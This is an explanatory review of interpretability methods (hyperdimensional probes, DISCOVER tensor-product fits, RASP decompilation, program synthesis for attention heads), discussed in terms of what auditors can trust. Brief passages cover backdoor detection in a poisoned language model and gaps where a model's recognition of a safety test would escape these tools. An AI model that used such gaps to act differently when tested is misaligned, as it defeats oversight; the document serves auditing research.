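### The Hyperdimensional Probe

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate activations into records of this kind. They built 114,099 analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso" from lists of currencies, family relations, word endings, arithmetic and other subjects. They then rearranged these, for example by swapping the two words of a pair, to get 395,944 training examples. Their codebook assigns a hypervector of 4,096 entries to each of the 2,996 distinct words in the analogies. The cosines between these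 hypervectors vary around 0 by 0.02, about as much as the formula predicts.

The method has four steps:

1. A language model processes the analogy without its last word, "peso".
2. An algorithm takes the activations at the final token from the second half of the layers, sorts them into five clusters of similar layers, and adds up the clusters' averages to get a single vector.
3. A smaller network with 55 to 71 million weights turns that vector into 4,096 numbers. Training pushes these towards the record of the complete analogy, including "peso".
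4. The probe unbinds words of the prompt from the result and reports any concept whose cosine exceeds 0.1, more than six times the typical chance value.

On analogies held back from training, the smaller network got 93% of the record's entries right on average. This should be compared with 75%, the score of a control that received shuffled activations. The control's outputs were nearly all close to −1. If ties become −1, three quarters of the entries in a two-pair record are −1, so a network can score 75% without using its input.

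For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and checked whether the probe's top concept was the missing word. They compared the probe with two other ways of reading activations. The first, logit attribution, applies the model's output layer to earlier layers to find which words score highest. The second was a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. They named each of its features by the words it promotes.

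| Model | Model's own next word | Logit attribution | Autoencoder, top 10 features | Autoencoder, top 100 | Hyperdimensional Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 26.7% | 30.0% | 6.3% | 40.2% | 69.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 36.9% | 41.3% | 20.5% | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 46.7% | 59.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.9% | 58.5% | 74.9% | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 52.9% | 71.4% | 52.6% | 89.3% | 87.9% |
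| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1% | 77.3% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 54.2% | 45.7% | 82.1% | 83.2% |

In two control tests on Llama 3.1, the probe's score fell to 8.0% with shuffled activations and to 9.9% when the researchers unbound concepts unrelated to the prompt. The probe therefore depends on the activations, but it may not find "peso" in them. Its training repeatedly paired "Mexico" in a currency analogy with "peso", so an activation that contained only "Mexico" and "currency" would be enough for the smaller network to produce "peso". The test uses the same pairs as the training data, in different wording.

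Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how much the probe's own learning contributes. They did find direct traces of it in about 2% of cases, where the probe returned a word that belongs with the prompt's word in a different kind of analogy, much as if it answered "Canberra" to a question about Australia's language. A stricter test would leave some pairs out of training. Another would train a second probe on scrambled pairs, such as Mexico always matched to "yen". If the second probe did equally well, the currencies would be coming from the probe itself rather than the language model.

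This matters most for Llama 4 Scout, which ranked the right word first only 8% of the time, although the probe found it 87% of the time. Bronzini and colleagues infer that the model's state contains the answer but the model often fails to output it. The inference is probably correct in most cases, because logit attribution, which involves no training on the pairs, found the word 77% of the time. The model's most likely next token was a blank space in 76% of cases, which is also a simple explanation for the failures. For GPT-2, the gap between the probe's 69% and the 30% from logit attribution is much harder to interpret.

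The comparison with the other methods isn't quite fair either, because only the probe learned from labelled pairs. The obvious baseline is an ordinary supervised probe trained on the same activations to name the missing word. Bronzini and colleagues did not test one, arguing that it would need a fundamentally different approach. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of their probe's success is due to the hypervectors.

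It is also unclear why the probe sometimes finds nothing. On average, it returned no concept for 12% of prompts. For Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, it returned none for about 1% of analogies on word endings and 90% of arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to". The paper suggests that the models represent abstract reasoning less richly, but arithmetic makes up only 6% of the corpus, so the probe may have had too few examples to learn from.

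In a second experiment, Bronzini and colleagues applied the method to questions about Wikipedia articles. The records were again unordered sums, which bundled the main words of each question and answer without binding them. The fit was much weaker, with an average cosine of 0.53 between predicted and correct records for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.24 for shuffled activations. After Llama wrote its answer, the concepts in its state were 4.8% less similar to those in the question than before, and 8.0% less similar when the answer was wrong. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the model makes mistakes because it loses focus on the question. That is possible, but the correlation between answer quality and remaining question concepts was only 0.2, and a wrong answer could itself have made the state less similar to the question.

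Researchers can't settle such matters with the main version of the probe because it translates only from activations to hypervectors. They can't edit a record, turn it back into an activation and see whether the model's answer changes. Bronzini and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, training a network that translates in both directions, with concepts for eight languages. To steer the model from one language to another, they removed the first language's direction from the model's activations and added the second's. Across the 56 ordered language pairs, the success rate averaged 64% and ranged from 20% to 96%.

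These preliminary results show that the language directions affect what the model writes. The edits don't test binding, since each replaces a single concept rather than a pair. They may also change more than the language. In the paper's example, a French phrase about a place in Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol.

### Tensor products

A tensor product representation binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, which produces a grid of numbers. Take cats = (2, 1) and dogs = (1, 3) again, with the roles subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leave out the verb. Then cats ⊗ subject is a grid with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and dogs ⊗ object has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). Adding them gives

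| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2 | 1 |
| Second row | 1 | 3 |

The first column is "cats" and the second is "dogs". If the dogs chase the cats, the columns swap. Multiplying the grid by (1, 0) picks out the first column, which gives the subject. With less convenient role vectors, the columns mix, but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that unbinding still recovers each filler exactly as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

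A tensor product takes more space than a bound hypervector. A filler of 100 numbers and a role of 50 make a grid of 5,000, whereas binding two hypervectors gives a vector of the same length as each of them. The two rules are closely related, because when a filler and a role have the same length, the diagonal of their grid is their elementwise product. Hypervector binding therefore keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product.

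### Replacing activations with an equation

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor products in 1987 as a way for neural networks to represent symbolic structures. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, test whether ordinary networks arrive at them without anyone designing them to. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates an activation E by

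E ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ is the vector for the i-th filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The weight matrix W turns the grid into a vector of the right length, and b is a fixed vector added at the end. W is needed because a network could hold the same structure in a stretched and rotated form that nobody would recognise from the raw numbers.

The researcher first decides which fillers and roles each input contains. For the list Q, M, Z, the fillers might be the three letters and the roles "first", "second" and "third". Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's activations. For the substitution test, McCoy and colleagues then replace the real activation with the equation's output, let the rest of the network run, and count how often it produces the complete correct answer.

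If an activation is a sum of separate terms for each position, then the activation for the list (2, 1, 7), minus the one for (3, 1, 0), plus the one for (3, 5, 0), must equal the one for (2, 5, 7). An ordinary network could easily violate this equation. Zhang and McCoy tested it in small networks that copy or reverse lists of digits, and in 99.2% of cases the result was closer to the activation for the predicted list than to that for any other candidate.

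McCoy and colleagues also began with small networks. They trained four kinds to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, and tried five sets of roles on each. Roles that count a letter's position from both ends worked best, with average substitution accuracies from 97.3% to almost 100%. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to an unordered sum, always fitted poorly. The 729 roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than the 21 based on position from both ends, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the success. The fit was looser when the networks sorted letters alphabetically, and for one transformer the best set of roles reached only 87.1%.

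### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next studied seven language models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo-2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They hypothesised that the activation at the full stop after a sentence or list summarises the preceding text. To test this, they trained a separate decoder for each model and layer to reconstruct the text from that activation alone. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", and usually reproduced more than 85% of lists and more than half of complex sentences exactly.

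Replacing the activation with the equation's approximation left the decoders' accuracy at 100% on simple sentences and close to the original level on lists. Accuracy on complex sentences rose, often by a wide margin. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real activation and 96% from the approximation.

McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has a symbolic structure with added noise, and that the equation reproduces the structure without the noise. They may be right, and the result is notable for the theory of how networks represent sentences. But the equation receives the actual words of the sentence, so it can restore words that the activation represented only faintly. An auditor who relied on the equation would overestimate what the model's state contains.

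Zhang and McCoy report that, for simple sentences, the fitted equations explained over 90% of the variation in the activations of models built to produce sentence summaries. For three ordinary language models, they report only that the figure was above 60%, so up to 40% of the variation in the state at the full stop could lie outside the equation. In the small digit networks, explaining an average of 94% of the variation was enough for nearly perfect substitution, so a good substitution score doesn't mean that the equation explains all of the variation.

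McCoy and colleagues themselves point out another weakness in the tests on the seven models. The decoders were new networks, so their success shows that the structure is available but not that the language model uses it.

### GPT-OSS-20b on its own tasks

To find out whether a model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks from four domains:

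- *Arithmetic:* expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- *Logic:* syllogisms with four possible conclusions.
- *Code:* the output of a short Python function.
- *Language:* turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question.

They replaced the activations at every token in the part of the prompt that varied, in all 25 layers, but kept the real activations for the fixed instructions. The model then wrote its answer from the approximations. With its real activations, it solved 76% of the syllogisms and at least 94% of the problems in each other task. The largest drop in average accuracy with the approximations was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

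McCoy and colleagues needed elaborate roles to achieve this. They assumed that each token's activation represents that token and all earlier ones, and that each role combines the earlier token's position with the current token's. One role, for example, is "the subject noun, as represented at the verb". They used 185 roles for arithmetic and 3,771 for the code task. Roles based only on word order did nearly as well on the language tasks. The work on this one model took over 3,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips and covered only prompts that follow a few fixed patterns.

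### Moving a word to another role

The equation also predicts how to edit a state. To change the state for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the state for "The polite economists stopped the tourists", one subtracts the term for "polite" as the object's adjective and adds the term for "polite" as the subject's adjective. If the model uses this structure, it should then continue the text as though the prompt had contained the second sentence.

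| Edit to GPT-OSS-20b's activations | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number: 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so that −14 becomes −34 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

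The average over all 31 types of edit was 90.3%, so some other types must have worked noticeably less well. When McCoy and colleagues edited the activation of the changed word but not those of later tokens, replacing one word with another still usually worked, but moving a word to another role often failed. The model apparently stores a word's identity mostly at its own token and spreads information about structure over later tokens.

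An edit could succeed by changing a word's position in the sentence instead of its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". Moving "popular" to the last noun takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. But in the first it moves from a phrase modifying the subject to the object, and in the second it moves from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would also work on the other.

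Edits on the matching sentence succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Of the 16 combinations with the wrong sentence, 12 succeeded at most 7% of the time, which is strong evidence that the edits work through grammatical structure. The other four, all involving relative clauses, succeeded 38% to 61% of the time, so for those sentences the edits seem to work partly through word order.

### Pairings that the equation has not seen

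A good fit alone doesn't show that the network uses a general rule to bind roles to fillers. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the equation can store an unrelated vector for every pairing, like the five million vectors for pairings such as "cats as subject". McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by using DISCOVER to fit, almost perfectly, an artificial network whose pairings they had filled with random numbers.

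They therefore withheld some pairings when fitting the equation. For example, they might fit it to sentences in which "scientist" is never the subject, then use it to predict the activation for a sentence in which "scientist" is the subject. This works only if the network represents "scientist" consistently across roles. On the artificial network with random pairings, the equation now failed completely. For comparison, if all the words are known but n of them are placed at random, the placement is right once in n! attempts, or half the time for two words and once in 120 for five.

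McCoy and colleagues discouraged separate storage by adding a penalty that favors fewer dimensions for the equation's fillers and roles. In tests on three language models with five new pairings per input, the penalty raised accuracy from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20b with two new pairings per prompt, measured on the data used to choose the penalty's strength.

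| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Passive | 100% | 100% |
| Present tense (no penalty needed) | 100% | – |
| Questions (no penalty needed) | 100% | – |

Arithmetic is the clear exception, since 43% is below the 50% expected from guessing the order. The equation fitted arithmetic well on familiar pairings, and editing the numbers also worked, but the equation did not generalize to a digit in a new position. The model may represent numbers differently in different positions, or the chosen roles may be wrong for this task.

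### Evidence of faithfulness

Like other probes, the Hyperdimensional Probe doesn't show whether a model uses the concepts found in its state. DISCOVER puts its description back into the network and predicts what happens after an edit. For GPT-OSS-20b, this meets the requirement that a faithful description remain accurate under intervention, but only for the six kinds of prompt. For the other six models, the evidence is closer to that of a probe because a separately trained decoder read their states.

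Even the substitution test is weaker than match accuracy in one respect, because it counts correct answers rather than answers that match the original model's. On syllogisms, GPT-OSS-20b is right 76% of the time with its own activations and about as often with the approximations. The two sets of correct answers could overlap on little more than half of the test. They probably overlap far more, but we can't tell from the published scores whether the approximated model makes the same mistakes as the original. An auditor would want that comparison first, and it only requires counting matching answers from the existing experiments.

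A larger limitation is that the equation describes the model's state but not what the model does with it. For 7 + −6 × 3, the equation supplies one term for each number and operator. Each entry of the approximated state is a sum of these separate terms, and no sum of a term that depends only on the first factor and a term that depends only on the second can equal their product for all values. The real network must therefore still compute −18 and −11 after the approximated state is substituted for its own. A proof about the equation would show how the model encodes an expression, but not that it evaluates the expression correctly. McCoy and colleagues say that they describe the structure of the representations, not how the network builds them, and they leave the later processing to future work. Methods that extract whole algorithms, so far from small transformers, aim to explain that processing.

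### What the choice of symbols can hide

Both methods require people to choose the symbols in advance. The probe can only output words from its codebook. If "deception" isn't among the 2,996 entries, a state that represents deception will produce either no concept or some other word that passes the threshold. Bronzini and colleagues stress that a codebook can be any size, but the probe also needs training examples for each entry, and someone has to know which concepts to include.

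In DISCOVER, a set of roles richer than the network's own will still fit. If a network counts positions only from the left, a fit with roles that count from both ends can reproduce its activations perfectly by ignoring the position from the right. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether networks use tensor products at all, not exactly which roles they use. They also assumed the same roles in all 25 layers of GPT-OSS-20b, although the layers probably differ. A successful fit therefore doesn't show that the model has a "subject" role in a given layer. The edits and the sentence pairs are better evidence for that claim. McCoy and colleagues note that an earlier version of DISCOVER learned its roles from the data, and they expect to need something similar for more varied text. Methods that find features without preset names avoid choosing roles in advance, but people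 then have to work out what the features mean.

The fillers are a more serious restriction for oversight, because in every DISCOVER experiment they are the letters, words and symbols of the input. The equation describes how the model represents its prompt and has no term for anything the model has inferred, such as that the user is a child or that the prompt comes from a safety test. If a model represented such an inference, it would be in the part of the activation that the equation leaves unexplained. The substitution would delete it, with little effect on the answers to tasks that a short program could solve.

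## Turning small transformers into programs

DISCOVER's equation describes a model's state but not the steps that follow from it. A program would also describe those steps, and people could read it, run it and give it to a proof tool. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract such programs from small transformers that they trained with standard methods. They call this decompiling, the programmers' term for recovering source code from compiled software.

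### Earlier routes from networks to code

Researchers first tried this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state after each item. If the hidden states fall into a few tight clusters, each cluster can serve as one state of a finite automaton. A table then lists the next cluster for each combination of current cluster and input.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *Opening the AI black box*. Their system, MIPS, searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns a task perfectly, groups its hidden states into clusters and looks for short formulas that reproduce the table. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states form four clusters, which MIPS encodes as two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning bit pairs to the clusters and keeps the one that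 gives the shortest Python program.

MIPS produced correct Python for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30, and both solved 19 of the tasks. But Michaud and colleagues excluded every task that their networks did not learn perfectly. The score therefore measures how often extraction works on small networks that make no errors, which are not the networks that most need auditing.

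Transformers are harder to convert because several of their features can share the same numbers. One solution is to design a transformer that always converts to code. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) give each variable its own place in the residual stream, restrict what each attention head can read, and translate the trained network into Python. The program is therefore faithful by construction, but such networks are hard to train. Friedman and colleagues could write a correct program for reversing a sequence within their design, but networks trained on the task from random weights got only about 24% of tokens right.

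*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which has similar restrictions. Its variables are single numbers, its arithmetic units usually take two inputs each, and training gradually turns soft choices into hard ones. A search program then fits a formula to each unit. The method does about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share and also handles tasks with continuous values. Neither design helps an auditor who receives an ordinary transformer.

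### Four operations and a three-line program

RASP is a programming language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in 2021, and a later compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang and colleagues do the reverse, turning transformers into programs written in a dialect they call D-RASP (Decompiled RASP).

A D-RASP variable holds a list of numbers for each position in the input. Every program starts with two variables. One is *token*, which has a 1 in the entry for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. The other, *pos*, marks the position's number in the same way. Four operations build on them:

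- *Select* scores pairs of positions. The score is q(i)ᵀ A k(s), where q(i) is one variable at the current position i, k(s) is another variable at position s, which can't be later than i, and A is a table of numbers. If A has large numbers on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the score is high when the two variables match.
- *Aggregate* converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average a variable over the positions. Select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head.
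- An *elementwise operation* applies one function to each position separately, as an MLP layer does.
- *Project* multiplies a variable by a table to produce a logit for each possible output token.

The program adds up the logits and converts them into probabilities. For a transformer trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, Huang and colleagues obtained a program that amounts to this:

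```
counts     = aggregate(no select, token)
logits     = project(counts, diagonal table)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

Suppose the string is "babcba", with a marker added at each end. The first line has no select, so all eight positions get equal weight. The average is 3/8 for b, 2/8 for a, and 1/8 each for c and the two markers. The diagonal table multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and sets the markers to zero, so the logits are 3,750 for b, 2,500 for a and 1,250 for c. The last line gives b almost all the probability.

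A program for copying a list of distinct numbers uses attention twice. Suppose the input is 7, 3, 9, then a separator, and the model has already written 7 and 3. For each position, the first select picks the position just before it, and the first aggregate stores the token found there. The position of the 9 in the original list therefore stores a 3. The second select looks for a position whose stored token matches the current token, 3, and the second aggregate fetches the token at that position, 9. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and earlier work had predicted that transformers would use it for this task.

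The variables in these programs are averages of actual input tokens or positions, so their meaning is clear until a learned elementwise function transforms them. Bakalova (2026) adds in a blog post that the programs apply to inputs of any length. Most earlier work on transformers instead looked for circuits, maps of the components that matter for one kind of prompt.

### Step one: an exact rewriting

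The first step relies on the residual stream being a sum. At the input, the vector at each position is E × token + P × pos, where E and P are the model's embedding tables. An attention head compares two such sums. Multiplying them out gives four products (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position), and each product becomes one select line. Each line has a table that combines the network's weights, with a row for each token or position instead of each neuron. The head then averages both *token* and *pos*, producing two new variables.

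Every later layer has to treat all these variables separately. With four heads per layer and each MLP split into one piece per variable, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a select for every pair of variables, so the fourth layer needs 4 × 2,000² = 16 million selects. The full translation of a four-layer model has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model. By the same formula, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like the smallest GPT-2, would need about 6 × 10³² lines.

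Layer normalisation complicates this. Before each head and each MLP, a transformer divides the numbers at a position by their standard deviation, which depends on all the variables at once, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation. They prove that if this substitution changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network.

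In trained networks, the substitution usually has some effect. Huang and colleagues fit the constants to minimise the damage, and they count the assumption as satisfied if the altered and partly pruned network still matches the original on at least 90% of inputs. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised network rather than the one they trained. Huang and colleagues also cite experiments by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to work without normalisation, with little loss of performance. But fine-tuning produces a new model, so an auditor would still have to show that it behaves like the original.

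### Step two: pruning and simple replacements

The second step removes everything that the output doesn't depend on. Each connection gets a gate, and closing the gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant. Training adjusts the gates and constants to keep the outputs close to the original network's, while a penalty for each open gate favors closing as many as possible. To avoid writing out millions of lines, Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole components. They expand only the remaining connections into separate paths, prune those paths, and then prune the individual selects.

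On the task of finding the most frequent letter, pruning reduced both the 56-line translation and the 16,201,616-line translation to three lines. The two pruned programs are essentially the same, although one network has four times as many layers as the other.

Next, the procedure replaces the remaining learned parts, where possible, with simple ones from a library. The library contains tables, such as "same token", "previous position" and "start marker", and functions, such as one that puts all the weight on the largest entry. In the published programs, library parts replaced 34% of the selects, 30% of the projects and 19% of the elementwise operations. The rest are still learned tables or functions. Huang and colleagues simplify these where they can and interpret them by eye from heat maps.

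The number of lines can therefore be misleading. The sorting program has only five lines, but one contains a table with over 22,000 entries, and another contains a learned function that matched nothing in the library. A nine-line program for copying lists in which no pair of neighbours repeats has a select table with more than 16 million entries. Friedman and colleagues' program for finding the most frequent token took 1,880 lines, or 666 after pruning, partly because their Python programs write out rules that D-RASP stores in tables.

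### What a 90% match means

Step one is exact but pruning is not, so the only evidence that the pruned program describes the network is how often the two match on a sample of inputs. Huang and colleagues count a match only when the program and the network make the same top prediction at every scored position, so one differing number in a sorted list makes the whole list a mismatch. They test on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, although the networks were trained on at most 50.

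They count a decompilation as successful if at least one pruned program reaches 90%, and then pick the shortest such program. They describe the 90% threshold as common sense. Choosing the shortest program favours those that only just pass.

| Task | Match after pruning | Match of final program | Final program's accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter, one layer | 98% | 99% | 100% |
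| Brackets nested up to four deep | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Sorting | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Counting from one number to another, first model | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Counting, second model | 94% | 86% | 86% |
| Three interleaved majority votes, two layers | 92% | 80% | 77% |
| Three interleaved majority votes, four layers | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The average match across all the decompiled models is 95%. However, two programs passed the threshold after pruning but fell below it when the library parts were added. The final version's figure is therefore the relevant one for anyone relying on such a program.

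A 90% match is low for an audit, because a proof about the sorting program might not hold for the network on up to 10% of inputs. The network sorts at least 97.8% of lists correctly at every tested length, while the program sorts 90% correctly, so most of their disagreements are errors that only the program makes.

The published figures for the copying program are inconsistent. The network is correct on at least 99% of inputs and the final program is correct on almost all of them, so their outputs should match on about 99% of inputs, but the reported figure is 94%. The figures may come from different samples.

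### Which networks decompile

Huang and colleagues chose their tasks to test the idea, from earlier theoretical work, that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if a short RASP program exists for the task. They trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on the longer inputs.

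| | Networks that handle longer inputs | Networks that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 |

The three failed algorithmic tasks were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even). In the formal-language tasks, the network has to list every symbol that could come next in a string that follows some rule, such as having balanced brackets.

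The pattern supports the idea, though it is weaker in a larger set of networks. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks from different random starting weights for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 handled longer inputs and 56 could be decompiled, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

### What a failed decompilation tells an auditor

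Huang and colleagues regard these failures as findings about the networks rather than shortcomings of their method, since a network that relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb has no short program to find. That is a reasonable reading of the six networks that couldn't handle longer inputs, but it doesn't fit the five formal-language networks that failed to decompile despite scoring 100% at every length. For brackets, the networks for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 decompiled and the one for depth 3 did not. It seems unlikely that depth 3 alone requires a messy solution. In all five cases, a constant couldn't replace layer normalisation. Such a network may have a simple algorithm that uses the division in layer normalisation.

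In one of the five failures, the network may not have fully learned its task, even though it scored 100%. The task is to recognise strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Earlier studies found that transformers struggle to do this perfectly, and theory predicts that no program in C-RASP, a related dialect, can do it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test was too easy to reveal the network's errors. An auditor who fails to decompile a network with perfect scores should therefore look for harder test cases before trusting the scores.

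A successful decompilation also holds only for the inputs used to measure it. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and mostly useless beyond 100, and tried to find programs that matched them on the short inputs alone. This now worked for three of the networks, but the programs don't explain why those networks fail on long inputs, because the programs and networks give different outputs there. The method still failed on the other three, so a network can be almost always right on a range of inputs without having a program that this method can find.

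### Several programs for one behaviour

An auditor might hope that a task has only one natural program. The ten networks per task show how far that is true:

| Task | Decompiled, out of 10 | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 7 | 7 | 4 |

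Seven different pruned networks can yield one program because D-RASP doesn't record which head or layer performs each operation. The results are also fairly stable when Huang and colleagues vary the pruning penalty. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that reached 90% gave the same program.

A network's algorithm can change during training even when its accuracy doesn't. To copy a list without repeated pairs of tokens, the network has to find where its last two tokens occurred earlier. After 3,300 training steps, one network did this by adding two separate match scores, one for each token. By the end of training, it instead used an MLP to merge three neighbouring tokens into a single symbol and compared those symbols. Both versions were over 99% accurate on the longest inputs. A program extracted from one version of a model can therefore inaccurately describe the next, even if every test score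 stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues found that different restrictions on the Discrete Transformer lead to different but equivalent programs for the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count duplicates. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96% accurate. They also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and several circuits can fit one algorithm.

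The choice of program matters most to someone who wants to edit the network, because they can overwrite a sorted list only if the network contains one.

Sun and Toneva check whether two networks share an algorithm without first extracting it. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, then test whether its hidden states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is near 1 if the two networks can't be told apart this way and near 0 if they can. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a sentence-completion task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families. An auditor could use this test to decide whether a program found in a small model might also describe a larger one.

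### From small transformers to language models

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a short RASP program, because it learns grammar, facts and many kinds of problem from varied text, while their networks each learned one task. They think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, since researchers have already found induction heads in them. Testing this would require changing the method, which works only for GPT-2-style models that give each position its own learned vector. Most newer language models represent position differently. Other researchers have started by writing code for individual attention heads.

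Language models may become useful decompilers. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn one of these networks back into Python. They could analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also decompiled three networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5. Again the programs chose the same moves as the networks in every state tested, even where the networks made mistakes.

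These networks were easy to decode because the models that wrote them had apparently planned a set of rules and then encoded them. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks in the usual way on three games that were not in the original experiment. From the weights of these trained networks, Astra identified where objects appear on the board, which a simple heat map of the first layer also shows, but it mostly missed what the actions do. In a whack-a-mole game, for example, it did not identify that the player hits a mole by standing still.

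Goworek and colleagues then gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra could read the weights but not run any code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, and in seven of ten when they came at the end. Guessing would get at least seven of ten right about 17% of the time. Astra did not find the trigger word in any run.

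## Replacing attention heads with Python code

Nobody has decompiled a whole language model, but some of its parts may be easier to translate. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use a language model to write Python programs that imitate single attention heads in models with up to three billion parameters. They then replace a head in the network with the best program for it.

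### From attention pattern to program

A head's attention pattern is a table with one row per token. The row lists how much weight that token puts on each token it can see, and the weights add up to 1. The head computes the table as

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

Q and K are lists of vectors that the head's trained weights produce from the hidden states, d is the length of each vector, and softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights. Hayes and colleagues look for a function that produces nearly the same table from the text alone:

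1. They run the target model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and record each head's patterns.
2. They summarise the patterns in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a Python function that would reproduce them on new sentences.
3. They score the function against the real patterns, show Claude the best and worst cases, and ask for one revision. Whichever version does better on held-out text goes into a library.
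4. They try the library's programs on every head and keep the best match for each.

The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models. It cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

The paper's example prompt concerns a head in GPT-2's first layer. In the sentence "He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile, nearly every token puts more than 97% of its weight on itself. A program for this pattern needs only three lines:

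```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    return tokens, np.eye(len(tokens))
```

The last line returns a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each token attends only to itself. The program would also fit a head that attends to every copy of the current word, if no test sentence repeats a word.

### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues measure the fit by overlap. They compare the two tables entry by entry, add up the smaller numbers and divide by the sum of the larger ones:

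overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

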